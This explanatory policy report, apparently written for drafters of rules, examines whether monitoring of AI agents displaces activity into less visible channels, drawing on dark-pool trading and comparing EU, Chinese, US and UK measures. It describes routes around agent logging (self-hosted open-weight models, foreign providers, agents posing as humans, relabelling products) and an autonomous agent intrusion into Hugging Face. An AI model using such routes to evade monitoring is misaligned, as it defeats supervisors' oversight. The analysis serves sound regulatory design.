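# Will oversight of AI agents push activity into unmonitored channels?

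## How off-exchange trading and AI agent monitoring work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools or on websites to pursue a goal, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. People use agents to book travel, write software, answer customers and buy things. Because agents act in the world and can act fast, researchers have looked for ways to track them, such as making agents identify themselves, requiring the companies involved to keep logs, or monitoring agents while they work. A rule that requires any of these measures will cover some ways of running an agent and miss others, so a user who finds the rule burdensome may run the same task in a way it doesn't cover.

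When stock market regulators restricted some forms of share trading, part of the trading moved to venues that publish less information. Economists have measured how much moved and where it went. Rules for AI agents could similarly push activity into less monitored channels. The trading record is the closest thing to a test of how large that shift might be and which rule designs keep it small.

Anyone drafting a rule for AI agents has reason to consider early whether users will move to avoid it. If a rule requires companies that host agents to log what the agents do, and the users a supervisor most wants to know about leave, the supervisor would have thorough records mostly of ordinary users. The drafter also starts from poor information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveys 30 widely used agent products. Researchers compiled it because some basic questions had no clear answers, including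 who develops the most influential agents and in which fields people deploy them. Without a count of where agents work before a rule takes effect, nobody can tell afterwards whether they moved.

### Where a share order can go

Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 5,000 shares of a large US company at no more than $40 each. The broker, usually through routing software, chooses where to look for a seller. *Where Do Stocks Trade?*, a guide from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists the main destinations: an exchange, an alternative trading system (the legal category that includes dark pools), or a dealer that fills the order itself. Trading anywhere other than a registered exchange is called off-exchange trading. *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a rule proposal from the Securities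 and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reports that 17 exchanges and 33 alternative trading systems handled US-listed shares in January 2026. Off-exchange trading had grown for two decades and accounted for 49.9% of the shares traded.

If the investor's offer goes to an exchange and no seller accepts $40 straight away, the exchange publishes it, and anyone with a data feed can see that somebody wants to buy 5,000 shares at $40. A venue that publishes buy and sell offers like this is called a lit market, and publishing offers before a trade is called pre-trade transparency. It helps everybody else judge what the share is worth, but it can hurt the investor, since other traders may notice a large buyer and buy first. *DVC mechanism*, a working paper from the European Securities and Markets Authority (Guagliano, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2020), describes this worry as one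 reason why European law allows exemptions from pre-trade transparency.

Once a seller accepts, the trade appears on the consolidated tape, a real-time public feed of US trades. Publishing a trade's price, size and time after it takes place is called post-trade reporting. Supervisors can also see the order itself and any earlier attempt by the broker to fill it elsewhere.

Exchanges are only partly lit because they let traders post hidden orders. The SEC calculated that at the median exchange in the second quarter of 2025, 30.7% of stock volume traded against hidden orders. A "lit" venue is therefore one where traders can display their orders, though an individual order may be invisible until it trades.

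The investor could instead send the same order to a dark pool, a trading venue that matches orders without displaying them beforehand. Institutions such as pension funds use dark pools to keep their large orders private. The wider market can't see the investor's order for 5,000 shares while it waits, though a few alternative trading systems do show offers to their own subscribers. Once the order is matched with a seller, the secrecy mostly ends. FINRA tells its members that US firms must report a trade as soon as practicable and no later than 10 seconds after execution. The trade then appears on the same public tape as exchange trades.

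The tape leaves out the name of the pool. FINRA later publishes each pool's weekly volume in each stock, after two weeks for the largest stocks and four weeks for the rest, as Private Banker International reported when the scheme began. Supervisors don't have to wait for this, because they get the order's record from the pool as they would from an exchange.

The last destination is a dealer. A wholesaler takes orders from the brokers that serve individual investors and fills most of those that can trade immediately, often by selling from its own stock of shares. A single-dealer platform does something similar for institutions. European rules use the term systematic internaliser for a dealer that regularly fills client orders from its own holdings. There may be nothing to see before the trade, since a wholesaler does not reveal the prices at which it will fill these orders. The dealer has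 to report the trade afterwards, and it then appears on the tape. According to Markets Media, FINRA publishes dealers' volumes on the same delayed schedule as those of dark pools, but it combines the figures for firms that average fewer than 200 such trades a day without naming them.

### Why "dark" does not mean unmonitored

Supervisors can follow the order to all of these places because they can inspect an audit trail, a record of orders and trades that the public cannot see. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the American one works. Every broker and venue that handles the 5,000-share order reports when it receives, routes or changes the order, cancels part of it, or executes the rest. Each report carries an order identifier. The system links these identifiers, in what the SEC calls a daisy chain, to reconstruct the order's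 full history across firms.

A coded customer ID does the same for people, letting a supervisor with a specific regulatory purpose follow one customer's trading across brokers and venues. Since January 2026 the system no longer has to collect customers' names, so a supervisor must ask the broker separately to identify the person behind a code. An older request system, electronic blue sheets, supplies names but covers only executed trades, so it doesn't help against a trader who places and cancels orders to move a price.

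A dark pool hides orders from other traders before a trade, but normally the public can see the trade afterwards and the supervisor can see the order. A move from an exchange to a dark pool therefore deprives the market of some published offers but takes very little information from the supervisor. By contrast, the supervisor may lose the record altogether if a user switches from a hosted agent to one that runs on a home computer. Share trading can show how readily people move once a rule makes one channel less attractive, but it is a much weaker guide to how much a supervisor would stop seeing.

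The audit trail is also expensive and still unsettled. Its 2026 budget is about $156 million, compared with the $55.8 million a year that the SEC expected when it approved the plan in 2016. In a letter published by Markets Media in August 2026, the SEC's chairman called for further changes to its costs, governance and funding. But without it, according to the SEC, supervisors had to piece together separate records from exchanges, brokers and clearing firms. That work was slow and error-prone, partly because the records often had no common field by which to match them, and monitoring of AI agents is roughly at that stage now.

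### Where a booking agent leaves traces

An employee might tell the company's AI agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and a hotel for under €600, and to pay with the company card. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes one such agent, Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser much as a person would. Such an agent uses the airline's ordinary website rather than a special channel.

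At least five parties or pieces of software could record the trip. The provider supplies the AI model or agent, and the deployer (here the employer) uses it. The agent software sits between them and turns the model's replies into clicks and keystrokes. The travel websites and the payment firm could also keep records.

| Place | What a record there could contain | What it would usually lack |
|---|---|---|
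| Model provider | Text and images sent to the model, its replies, the time, the session and the customer account | What the agent then did on the airline's site, and with which tools |
| Agent software | Every step: pages opened, forms filled, tools called, errors | Independence, since whoever runs the software controls the record |
| Deployer | Who asked for the trip, the €600 limit, the permissions granted, the result | Steps that the agent software does not pass on |
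| Airline or hotel website | Visits, clicks, the booking, the passenger's name, the network address | The instruction, the provider's identity, often the fact that an agent was involved |
| Payment firm | Amount, merchant, time, card account | Everything before the payment, and whether a person or an agent pressed the button |

One company may occupy several rows. For example, a provider that also runs the browser its agent works in can record nearly every step. When different companies hold the records, even good records are not enough on their own. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) analyses this split for agents that call a hosted model. The provider has detailed logs tied to an account but cannot see what the agent does in the outside world. The affected website's operator can see the agent's actions but cannot tell which provider, let alone which account,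 was behind them.

Their example is a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. No one knew that the attacker was OpenAI's agent until the two investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic pointed to OpenAI. Both companies had good evidence, but an identifier like the one a stockbroker's order carries would have linked it automatically.

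The table also suggests which records a user could avoid. If the employee downloads a model and runs it on a private machine, the provider has no record, and the agent software's record exists only if the employee chooses to keep one. The airline and the payment firm still have theirs, because booking a trip, unlike doing private research, requires using other companies' systems.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

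*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard way to sort the possible measures. It defines "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and divides the measures into agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It uses "deployer" for whoever runs a system and serves it to users, which is often the provider. The measures work together, but they differ greatly in what they leave for a supervisor to examine.

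An agent identifier is a marker showing that an AI agent is acting and, in some designs, who is responsible for it. For the Lisbon trip, it could be a short line of data attached to each request the agent sends to the airline. Chan and colleagues say a designer must choose which of the agent's outputs carry the marker, who can read it, and how specific it is. With a vague identifier, the airline learns only that some agent is at work, while a specific one lets it identify the particular agent and, through an attached "agent card", its user, its permissions and the companies behind it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for persistent identifiers that distinguish individual instances. Without them, two copies of the same agent, one working for the employee and one for a fraudster, would look identical in a log.

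An agent that uses a website like a person, as Operator did, does not have to present an identifier, and Chan and colleagues concede this. They suggest that websites could refuse agents without one, at least for risky actions, but that only works if the website can recognise an agent that is passing for human.

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, with the option of stepping in. A provider might pause the booking if the total passes €600, or block the agent if it starts to send card details to an unfamiliar site. Neither requires storing anything. Chan and colleagues draw a comparison with messaging services, which can delete abusive messages on sight without keeping everybody's chat history. When they wrote, some cloud companies offered business customers a service without stored logs, on condition that the company could monitor for abuse in real time.

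This matters for drafting rules because a provider could monitor every agent conscientiously and still have nothing to give a supervisor six months later. Live monitoring also catches only what a checker can recognise at that moment, so it suits clear limits such as spending caps and forbidden tools better than slow or subtle harms. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring can cope with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no person could match. Chan and colleagues expect the monitoring to be automated for much the same reason. Automation deals with the speed but doesn't make the agents' decisions easier to interpret.

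An activity log is a stored record of what someone asked an agent to do and what it did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that each entry link the original request, the agent's permissions, the policy that applied, the tool it used, the data it touched, the time, any check on the result and any referral to a person. The paper also proposes showing different readers different views of the record. If an agent cancelled a hotel guest's reservation by mistake, the employee using the agent would see the steps that matter and the current state of the booking. An auditor would also need the versions of the model and the policy, and any override. The guest should see only the cancellation, the reason given for it, who is responsible and how to get it put right.

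Of the monitoring measures, logs most resemble a securities audit trail, but they also give honest users the most reason to leave. If an agent handles someone's travel, post and shopping, a log of the agent is more or less a log of the person. Chan and colleagues point out that companies likewise worry about exposing their trade secrets, and that providers compete by promising to keep less data. So moving to a less visible channel need not be a sign of guilt, any more than a pension fund's use of a dark pool is. People with something to hide will make the same move, so a supervisor will find it hard to tell why any particular user left.

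### What counts as displacement

Displacement is the movement of activity to another channel because of a rule. In 2018, for example, Europe capped some dark pool trading, and Guagliano and colleagues found that part of the trading in the capped shares then appeared in periodic auctions, venues that gather orders for a very short time and trade them at one price. Supervisors should worry when activity moves to a less visible channel, meaning a provider, venue, protocol or way of running agents that leaves them fewer records than the channel the rule covers.

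A fall in activity where a rule applies doesn't measure how much activity moved elsewhere. If, hypothetically, hosted agents make 1,000 bookings a day and the figure drops to 700 after a logging rule takes effect, some of the 300 lost bookings may have stopped rather than moved to unlogged channels.

- 50 of the missing 300 would have left anyway, because running a model at home had become cheaper.
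- 100 stopped being agent bookings at all. People booked by hand or didn't travel.
- 30 moved to an airline's own booking agent, outside the rule but with equally good records.
- 120 moved to agents that users run themselves and that leave supervisors almost nothing.

The rule drove out 250 bookings and displaced 150 of them. The displacement share, the fraction of driven-out bookings that reappear in less visible channels, is 120 out of 250, or 48%.

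That result is not necessarily bad. The recorded share is the share of all activity, on any channel, that leaves a record supervisors can obtain. With the rule in force, it is 730 of the 900 remaining agent bookings, or 81%. The rule has about doubled that share if supervisors could previously obtain records of only 400 bookings in 1,000, but has lowered it if hosted services already kept usable logs of 950. The displacement share is the same in both cases, so a drafter needs the recorded share as well.

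The 100 bookings that stopped need to be judged separately. The rule was meant to stop fraudulent bookings, but stopping useful ones is a loss. A supervisor won't find either kind in another channel, because they no longer take place.

The 50 are the hardest to identify, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. The same problem arises in share trading. The SEC attributes the spread of trading across so many venues partly to its own rules and partly to better technology, electronic trading and lower transaction costs, which would have encouraged that spread whatever the rules had been. Agents that people run themselves could likewise become more common because they get cheaper and better. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all of that growth to the rule.

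European law lets venues hide an order that is large compared with the normal size for that share, on the reasoning that showing it would move the price against the person placing it. A fund that used this exemption before a rule change and still uses it has not moved. But a trader who starts bundling small orders to reach the size threshold after the change has moved because of the rule, which counts as displacement even if it is legal. An agent rule that exempted purchases under €100 would likewise attract both users whose agents already made small purchases and users who changed their agents' purchases to qualify. A supervisor could tell them apart only by knowing how large agents' purchases were before the rule began.

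## Setting out what an agent monitoring rule covers

A supervisor can't tell whether users have moved outside a rule without knowing where the rule stops. Few rules state this in one place. The definitions limit a rule's reach, and so do its thresholds, its exemptions and the date it takes effect. Five questions bring these limits together:

1. Who bears the duty? It could be the provider, the deployer, the website the agent visits, or a person running an agent at home.
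2. What triggers it? A rule may depend on the agent's purpose, the size of a company, or the technical route the agent takes to a website.
3. What must someone record? It could be the agent's identity, every action, or only events that bear on risk.
4. Who may see the record, and who may delete it?
5. What is exempt, including anything the definitions leave out without mentioning it?

Suppose a country required companies that host AI agents to log every purchase above €100, keep the log for a year and give it to the consumer authority on request. The rule clearly exempts smaller purchases, but it also exempts agents that people host themselves and agents that fill a shopping basket but leave a person to press the "buy" button. These last two exemptions are easier to miss because the wording doesn't state them. A drafter would find them only by asking who hosts the agent and what counts as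 its purchase.

### Which of the 2026 measures bind anyone

Governments have answered these questions differently in the EU AI Act, a Chinese policy document, a US Senate bill and a letter from UK regulators. Only the EU AI Act is law.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. Its logging and monitoring duties cover "high-risk" systems, which are mostly AI systems used in listed fields such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed fields and a year later for products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 instead. The new dates depend on an amendment to the Act, so a drafter can check them in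 the current text of Article 113. If they hold, there will be almost no European evidence before 2028 of how deployers respond to these duties.

China's Implementation Opinions on agents date from 8 May 2026, and accounts differ on how binding they are. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes an English translation, says sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements, testing and product recalls. In the translated text, however, the authorities are to decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors, then apply such measures in line with existing laws and standards. Much of the rest is more tentative. Officials are to "explore" registration platforms for agents and "study" the architecture of an internet built for them.

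Official descriptions also suggest that the document is guidance. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the Chinese government carries on its website, calls it "guidelines" from the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official presents the document as a way of carrying out an earlier State Council policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create administrative penalties, and a document titled "opinions" is ordinarily none of these.

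The Opinions therefore appear to direct officials rather than bind companies. A company that leaves its agent unregistered today breaks no duty under them, though China's existing data and cybersecurity laws still apply. Companies in healthcare, transport, media and public security could come under binding duties without a new statute, because the Opinions support mandatory standards in those sectors.

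The US measure is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has no legal force.

The introduced bill, S. 5051, has the same basic structure as the June draft. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, lists the bill's main parts as a right to delegate tasks to an agent, a duty on platforms to admit agents, duties on agents, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The finer details below come from the draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), so anyone relying on a particular clause should compare it with S. 5051.

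The UK measure is a letter that creates no new duties. Four regulators sent it to ministers on 16 November 2026 about personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The regulators, which work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), are the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and Ofcom, which oversees communications. DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their joint work and a statement of what they expect from firms. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes a passage in which the regulators complain that firms' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open".

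KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), based on two published summaries, finds no new rule in the letter. Firms must meet their existing obligations before launch, check whether they need authorisation or registration, and guard against fraud, unexpected data sharing and misleading recommendations. Banks and telecoms companies keep their duties to customers who act through an agent. The regulators had already explained in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents.

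### Who has to act, and when

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so its high-risk duties depend on what a system is for. An agent that books an employee's trip is outside the listed fields, however independently it works. If the same employer uses an agent to rank job applicants, that agent is in a listed field, even if it only reads CVs. Its provider has to build in logging and monitor the system after sale. The employer, as deployer, has to monitor it in use and tell the provider about risks.

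China's Opinions would also sort agents by field and potential impact, but they leave the authorities to choose which fields are sensitive. For everyday office work and entertainment, they propose self-assessment, reporting of information, management by platforms and industry self-regulation. If officials create the registration platforms, these would hold information about developers, deployment methods, interfaces and compliance certificates. A company can therefore see roughly where heavier duties might fall, but can't yet tell whether its own agent would have to register.

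Whether Warner's bill applies to an agent depends on the route the agent takes. Large platforms would have to open special interfaces through which agents could shop, post or change account settings for their users. An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used one of these interfaces. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, so an agent could book through a hotel website with 2 million US customers without its provider having to register.

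Providers would want to register mainly to gain access to platforms. The draft would require platforms to admit registered agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, though platforms could refuse agents that fail reasonable security standards. This requirement has some value because retailers already treat agents very differently. KBY Technologies, citing The Register, reports that Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, while Walmart has invited them in through its own gateway.

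The draft also counts anyone who runs an agent solely on their own behalf as a provider, with the same duty to register before using the special interfaces. The FTC could make this easier if it let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, but a home user would still have to know the duty existed.

In the UK, an agent is covered when it does something that existing law already regulates. An agent that moves money may fall under financial rules, and one that handles personal data falls under data protection law. This approach covers new kinds of agent without new legislation, but a firm has to work through several bodies of law to learn its duties, and a supervisor won't get a list of the agents in use.

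### What the records contain and who can read them

The EU Act requires less than the complete activity log described earlier. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and those events must help people identify risks and monitor the system. For most systems, though, the Act doesn't prescribe the fields of each entry, so two providers could both comply with logs that a supervisor would struggle to combine.

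Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the authorities can obtain a provider's logs through a reasoned request. Several companies may each hold part of an agent's record, as with the Lisbon trip, so all of them could comply by keeping the logs under their control without anyone holding the whole sequence.

Warner's draft is more specific about what agents must record but gives the supervisor a weaker position. An agent must keep real-time records of the actions it takes for a user and show them to that user on request, except for any records the user has already told it to delete. This is sensible if the purpose is to let consumers check on their agents, but much less useful for detecting fraud by the user, who could order the evidence deleted. The FTC could use its ordinary investigative powers to demand records, but only those that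 still exist.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the introduced bill as requiring "real-time auditable records". A drafter borrowing from the bill should check whether the deletion exception survives in S. 5051, because an auditable log that the user can erase is a different kind of safeguard from one that lasts. The draft also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops US technical standards, to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration and for keeping auditable records of its actions. Common formats could eventually help supervisors link records from different companies.

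Another provision would require a platform that refuses an agent on privacy or security grounds to report its reasons to the FTC. The public could see the report after personal and commercially sensitive details are removed. These reports wouldn't cover agents that never tried to use the interface, but they could show the kinds of agents that platforms refuse and why.

China's Opinions put more emphasis on identifying agents than on logging their behaviour. The proposed platforms would manage agents' digital identities and let agents declare their capabilities, so that other agents and services could find them. For key uses, the Opinions propose exploring blockchain (a shared record that is difficult to alter afterwards) and related technologies to make an agent's behaviour verifiable and traceable. They do not specify which behaviour to record, how long to keep the records, or who may read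 them. Users would keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to overrule them, but this right does not amount to access to a log.

| | EU AI Act | China's Opinions | US AI AGENT Act (June draft) | UK regulators' letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with postponed dates for high-risk duties agreed in May 2026 | Guidance to authorities | Senate bill in committee | Statement of expectations under existing law |
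| Who bears the duty | Providers and deployers | Authorities for now, companies if binding rules follow | Agent providers, including people who run their own agent, and large platforms | Firms launching agents and their commercial partners |
| Trigger | A listed high-risk use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Field and potential impact | Use of a large platform's agent interface | An activity that existing law regulates |
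| Record | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Possible digital identities and traceable actions in key uses | Registration and actions taken for the user | Nothing new |
| Who may see it | The company holding the log, and authorities on request | Not settled | The user, and the FTC through an investigation | Depends on the existing law |
| Exempt or treated lightly | Other uses, and people using AI for purely personal purposes | Everyday office work and entertainment | Smaller platforms, and records the user has had deleted | Nothing new |
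| Boundary a deployer might use | Whether the use counts as high-risk | Whether the field counts as sensitive | Whether the agent uses the special interface or an ordinary browser | Whether the firm itself carries on a regulated activity |

### Where a deployer could fall outside the rule

A company can cross one of these boundaries without breaking the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies this as "avoision", conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To meet the paper's tests, the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against the law's purpose, and make economic sense for the company.

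The EU Act gives companies a financial reason to reduce their duties under it while staying within its wording. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. The heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

The study sorts such conduct by its target. A company can try to place its system outside the law's scope, inside an exemption, or in a category with lighter duties. Japan set a precedent for using exemptions this way when it killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption in international whaling rules. The possible responses to the AI Act are mostly hypotheses, since Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing these things. These hypotheses can help drafters find weak points in a rule, but they don't show how many deployers would exploit those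 weak points.

One suggested way to avoid the Act is a "human veneer". The provider of the hiring agent could have it offer advice that a recruiter is free to ignore, then argue that the agent lacks the autonomy required by the Act's definition of an AI system. This argument looks weak because that definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. The recruiter's freedom to ignore the advice also does little to protect applicants, since the study points out that people tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI.

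A boundary within the listed fields is more useful to the provider. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment, provided they pose no significant risk. An agent that copies dates and qualifications from CVs into a table might qualify. An agent that ranks the applicants probably would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. The two products could differ by a single feature, which the provider might add in a later update.

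Companies might also present a product as general-purpose. Yew and colleagues give the example of a provider that could market a model for many uses, including teaching, and face lighter duties than it would for a dedicated teaching system. The same could happen in hiring. But the Act can treat whoever gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose as its provider. An employer who sets up a general-purpose office agent to recruit staff may therefore take on the duty to build in logging, perhaps without realising it and without control over the software.

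The Act's broad exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. Releasing the hiring agent's code and model under an open-source licence would therefore not remove the logging duty.

Moving servers abroad is also an unreliable way to escape a rule tied to the people an agent affects. The Act covers foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might place a human decision-maker outside Europe between the agent and the European office, then claim that only the human's decision crossed the border. They also describe how Google pointed to the remote location of its servers when fighting a claim under an Illinois privacy law. The court declined to dismiss the case, focusing on the fact that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

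Some of these manoeuvres don't require users to switch software. If the provider relabels its hiring agent and stops keeping logs, the employer keeps using the same software for the same work. A supervisor counting users who switched channels would find no displacement, even though the share of activity being recorded had fallen. Measuring a rule's effect therefore requires tracking changes in labels and product features as well as changes of provider.

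Companies and regulators could have a similar argument about labels under the Chinese tiers. Suppose a bank's agent drafts letters to borrowers and also suggests which loans to refuse. The bank could call it an office assistant, while a regulator would focus on its role in refusing loans. The Opinions refer to both application scenarios and potential impact, which gives the regulator grounds to look past the product's name. But it will be unclear how far regulators will do so until the authorities publish lists or tests.

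Warner's bill has a wider gap. Under it, providers must register when their agent uses the special interface, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's own browser and acts as the user. The Lisbon agent works this way. Its provider would give up the guaranteed access but could avoid registration, at least on websites that don't detect and block the agent.

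The draft's definition of an agent creates a second difficulty, because it covers software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Under a literal reading, software that works secretly or without documentation is not an agent, so none of the duties apply to it. A court might reject that reading as absurd. A drafter could avoid the dispute by defining an agent according to what it does and listing transparency and documentation among the duties.

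The draft prevents one way of avoiding responsibility. An agent can pass its authority to another company's agent only if the user specifically agrees, and the second agent then owes the same duties. Without this clause, a registered agent could accept the employee's request and hand the booking to an unregistered one.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator warned technology firms that calling themselves providers does not remove the need for authorisation. For example, a start-up whose agent moves customers' savings between accounts can't assume it is exempt because it calls itself a software supplier.

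The boundary is then the regulated activity. An agent that only compares hotel prices would probably need no financial licence, though consumer and data protection law would still apply. The position is less settled for agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Loosemore notes that the regulators' letter focuses on harm to consumers, and knows of no published UK government position on these agents. Claiming a benefit for somebody could affect them more than booking a hotel, but the letter gives developers little guidance on how a government department will respond to an agent that does so.

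## Listing the less visible channels and what it costs to use them

Suppose a country requires logging of hosted agents, and a small travel firm that books trips through one would rather not have its bookings logged. The firm could move to a provider abroad, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on its own machines. Its staff could switch to their personal accounts. It could also choose an agent that presents itself to websites as a human visitor, or connect its agent directly to other companies' agents and tools, with no shared log of what passes between them.

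Moving to any of these channels has a drawback, which may be a weaker model, a higher bill, extra programming work or legal risk. Most of these moves also leave records somewhere. A supervisor should worry about channels that have only minor drawbacks and leave few records, though fewer channels meet both conditions than one might expect. The channels also overlap. For example, an employee's personal account may be with a foreign provider.

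### Hosted providers in other jurisdictions

Switching to a foreign provider can take very little work. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot on its release day, using a general-purpose tool that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface. A firm whose software supports that interface may only have to change an address and an account key, though it would be wise to test the new model before letting it handle customers' money.

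The firm wouldn't necessarily save money. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Willison, that matches OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The savings are larger for users who don't need a leading model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks.

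These prices would draw users abroad even if nobody regulated agents, which makes displacement harder to measure. The head of the software company Kong told Axios in July 2026 that use of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were too expensive. That is one supplier's impression, and it doesn't show how many customers chose a foreign host or used the models as agents. A drafter who wants to measure this channel would have to ask domestic firms which providers they pay.

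The legal risk depends on whether the rule covers foreign providers that serve domestic users, as the EU AI Act does in some cases. The travel firm would also send passengers' names and itineraries to another country, which data protection law may restrict.

Moonshot could hold a log as detailed as a domestic provider's, but the supervisor would find it harder to get, because a foreign company may ignore the request and a foreign government may decline to help. At home, the airline still has the booking, and the firm's bank can see payments to Moonshot. Those payments would show roughly how much the firm uses the service, but not what its agent did.

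The firm's own software may have a fuller record, depending on its settings. Willison says the command he used to reach Moonshot doesn't log results, so he had to save them himself. A firm could end up without records because of a default like that, without meaning to hide anything.

### Open-weight models on a user's own machines

Figures for the use of open-weight models greatly overstate this channel, because many people use these models through a hosting company. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models, reported in *State of AI* (2025) that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025. Those requests all went through at least one company that could have kept a record. A rule covering hosting companies would therefore reach much of the open-weight market. There is no comparable central count of private use.

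Someone who switches from closed to open-weight models now gives up only months of progress in capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to firms that can't or won't use a Chinese model. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

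The lag is longer for some work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put two recent open-weight models level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of AISI's newer range.

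Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test data is public, but eight to ten months where it is private. This may be because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. A firm with unusual work might therefore lose more by switching to an open-weight model than it would expect from public test results.

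Hardly any of this matters for booking a flight to Lisbon. OpenAI's Operator was booking flights in January 2025, so a model several months behind today's best should manage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, for which users have little reason to pay for the best. A lag of months is a real deterrent only to people whose tasks are near the limit of what AI can do.

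Hardware is a bigger obstacle. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, equivalent to about 47 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. In practice the firm would need a specialised server. If a server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, that is $100,000 a year before electricity and staff, enough to buy 10 billion tokens of output at Moonshot's hosted price. A small travel firm is unlikely to need nearly that many. Smaller open-weight models run on a good home computer, but they are further behind than Kimi.

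The tradeoff is different for someone planning a crime, because a hosted model that refuses to help is of little use to them, however capable it is. A hacker therefore gives up very little by moving to an older model that complies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks it was given. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that users can easily bypass the safeguards on open models because no one controls access.

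Older models can also do serious damage. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Criminals who want this kind of help have a reason to run their own models with or without a logging rule, so finding them doing it after a rule took effect wouldn't show that the rule was the cause.

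A firm that runs the model on its own hardware leaves dependable records only with the websites and payment firms its agents use, as with the Lisbon trip. If the firm rents machines from a cloud company instead, the cloud company knows who it is, what hardware it rented and for how long, but normally doesn't read what runs on the machines. The cloud company's records could therefore show that the firm had enough computing power for a large model, but not that an agent had booked anything.

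### Employees' personal accounts and unapproved tools

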